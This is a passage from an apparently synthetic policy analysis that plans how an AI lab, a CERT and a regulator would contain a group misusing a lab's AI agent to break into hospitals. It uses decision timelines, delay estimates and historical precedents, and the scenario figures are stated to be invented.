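| 24 (10 p.m. Sunday) | Managers decide which emergency limits to lift | The regulator gets a fuller notice, and the CERT keeps helping the hospitals | Labs delete personal details that matched nothing |

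The next table gives the main decision at each hour. The information is always incomplete, so each decision needs a fallback.

| Hour | Decision | Owner | What the owner knows | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Is the report genuine? | Lab's duty officer | The caller's name and a list of times | Call back on the CERT's published number |
| 1 | Which hospitals need a call first? | CERT's duty officer | The lab's list of targets, but not who has intruders | If a hospital's security staff don't answer, call its main switchboard |
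| 2 | Should the lab stop the linked accounts together? | Incident manager | The accounts behave alike, but one belongs to a real software company | A deputy decides after 15 minutes without an answer |
| 4 | Has the attack stopped? | Incident manager, with the CERT | The lab sees no activity, but some hospitals haven't replied | If attempts continue, disable the agent for all new accounts |
| 8 | Should every hospital get a warning? | Head of the CERT | How the group got into at least one hospital | If the method is still unclear, send the warning signs alone |
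| 24 | Which limits can the lab lift? | A named executive | What investigators have found and what they still can't explain | Keep the limits for another 12 hours |

The callback at hour 0 takes two minutes. Without it, anyone who can imitate a CERT officer could get a competitor's account shut down.

The analyst should pause the first account at 10:30 p.m. unless there is already good evidence of others. Pausing it could tip off the group, but the analyst doesn't yet know whether other accounts exist. If there is only one, waiting until 1 a.m. allows 15 more attempts. If there are four equally busy accounts, pausing one early prevents about four attempts at most, and none if the group moves the work to the other three, as the count of 18 assumes. The pause must also end any tasks the agent is running, or the agent may keep working after its user has lost access.

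The police might ask the lab to leave the accounts open so they can trace the group. Each extra hour would allow six more attempts and an expected 0.3 break-ins. An hour's delay might be worth that risk if an arrest is close, but a weekend's would not.

At hour 2 the incident manager learns that the group stole one of its four accounts from a company that sells appointment software. The lab should cancel only the stolen key if it can, and otherwise pause the account and phone the company.

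The warning to other labs goes out before the 1 a.m. shutdown because the shutdown will send the group looking for another model.

### Dividing the work

The lab can see the group's conversations and close its accounts, which the CERT can't do. The CERT knows whom to call at each hospital, while a lab analyst who phones at 11 p.m. may sound like a scammer. The CERT can also tell whether the attempts have really stopped.

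The regulator has the least to do on the first night. It needs to know about the attack, and the law may set a deadline for that, but it shouldn't have to approve each pause. Ortega instead has a single agency receive the report, coordinate containment, investigate later and order changes. The lab then makes one phone call, and the government works from one set of facts. But the agency that asks for the lab's help on Saturday could demand its records three weeks later, which gives the lab a reason to hold back. The lab is likely to tell more to a CERT that can't punish it, and the CERT can forward a short notice to the regulator.

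Ortega's precedents for government containment also vary widely in speed. US aviation authorities closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001. But Soviet authorities took 36 hours to evacuate the town nearest Chernobyl, and Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours after the accident at Three Mile Island. At six attempts an hour, those delays would allow 216 and 336 attempts. The aviation authorities could act quickly because they already controlled the airspace, whereas a regulator has no such control over a lab's accounts.

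### Where the 27 hours go

The slower lab is unprepared rather than lazy or reckless, and its small delays add up. The times here are invented, but most resemble delays in real cases.

| Step | Unprepared | Prepared | What removes the delay | Attempts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the report | 13 h | 0 h | A phone line that staff answer at any hour | 78 |
| Analysts find the linked accounts | 5 h | 1.5 h | Details in the report that the lab can search for | 21 |
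| They reach someone who can decide | 3 h | 0.5 h | An on-call manager and a named deputy | 15 |
| The lab approves the action | 8 h | 0.5 h | Rules agreed in advance, with legal review afterward | 45 |
| An engineer carries it out | 1 h | 0.5 h | A control that staff have practiced using | 3 |
| **Total** | **30 h** | **3 h** | | **162** |

The phone line provides nearly half the benefit and is probably the cheapest change if the lab already has someone on duty. Agreeing on the rules in advance provides more than a quarter. Faster controls add very little here, though they would matter more at a lab that had already fixed everything else.

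The table starts at hour 0, so it overstates the benefit of preparation. Including the eight hours before the call, the prepared lab's total is 66 attempts, compared with 228 for the unprepared lab, a reduction of 71 percent instead of 90 percent. To do better, the prepared lab would have to notice the attack before the CERT called. If its own alarms had detected the group by 4 p.m. and it had taken the same three hours to respond, its total would have been 30.

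### Which steps people have tried

Much of this timeline has a precedent in elections or cyber response, but labs have tried less of it in public.

| Step | Closest precedent | Evidence for AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| The CERT contacts the service the attackers are using | The CERT and Danish network staff traced two hackers together in 1991 | OpenAI and Anthropic work with authorities, but publish few response times |
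| The lab stops accounts within hours | Facebook removed false election posts within two hours in 2018 | Labs close accounts regularly, but three hours for a linked group is untested in public |
| The CERT gives victims specific details | Heartbleed emails made operators act sooner | Anthropic contacted victims of the 2025 espionage campaign during a ten-day investigation |
| An analyst acts under rules agreed in advance | Facebook prepared its break-glass measures before the 2020 election | CISA recommends this for cyber defenders, but no public test shows how it works at a lab |
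| Labs warn one another overnight | Researchers alerted Facebook and Twitter to the same false post in 2020 | Untested in public |
| The regulator gets a short notice while the CERT leads | NIS2 separates early warnings from full reports | Untested for AI misuse |

The two steps at the bottom are the most likely to fail. A CERT could test both on a Saturday evening by phoning two labs with a fake case and checking whether each reaches the other's duty officer before midnight. The CERT would have to tell someone senior at each organization beforehand, so that nobody closes a real customer's account.

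### If the group moves

Suppose the group opens an account at a second lab at 3 a.m., two hours after the first lab shuts it out. If the second lab has the warning and finds the account within an hour, the group makes six more attempts, compared with 180 if the lab has no warning and takes 30 hours.

| First lab | Second lab | Attempts after hour 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Contains in 3 h | Warned, contains in 1 h | 24 |
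| Contains in 3 h | Not warned, contains in 30 h | 198 |
| Contains in 30 h | Not warned, contains in 30 h | 360 |

Without a warning, the first lab's excellent response gives the hospitals only two quiet hours before the attempts resume.

An open-weight model is worse for responders because there is no account to close. Suppose the group needs 12 hours to set one up, and the weaker model succeeds in only one of every 40 attempts. The group resumes its attacks by 1 p.m. on Sunday and, at 144 attempts a day, gets into three or four hospitals daily.

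The best use of those 12 hours is to make the hospitals harder to attack. The automated attacks in CISA's alert use the same techniques and target the same weaknesses as older ones, so a repair that keeps out the lab's agent should also work against the downloaded model. But email alone may be too slow, as it was for most operators after Heartbleed. The CERT should phone the most exposed hospitals on Sunday morning and use whatever the lab knows about the group's targets to decide whom to call first.
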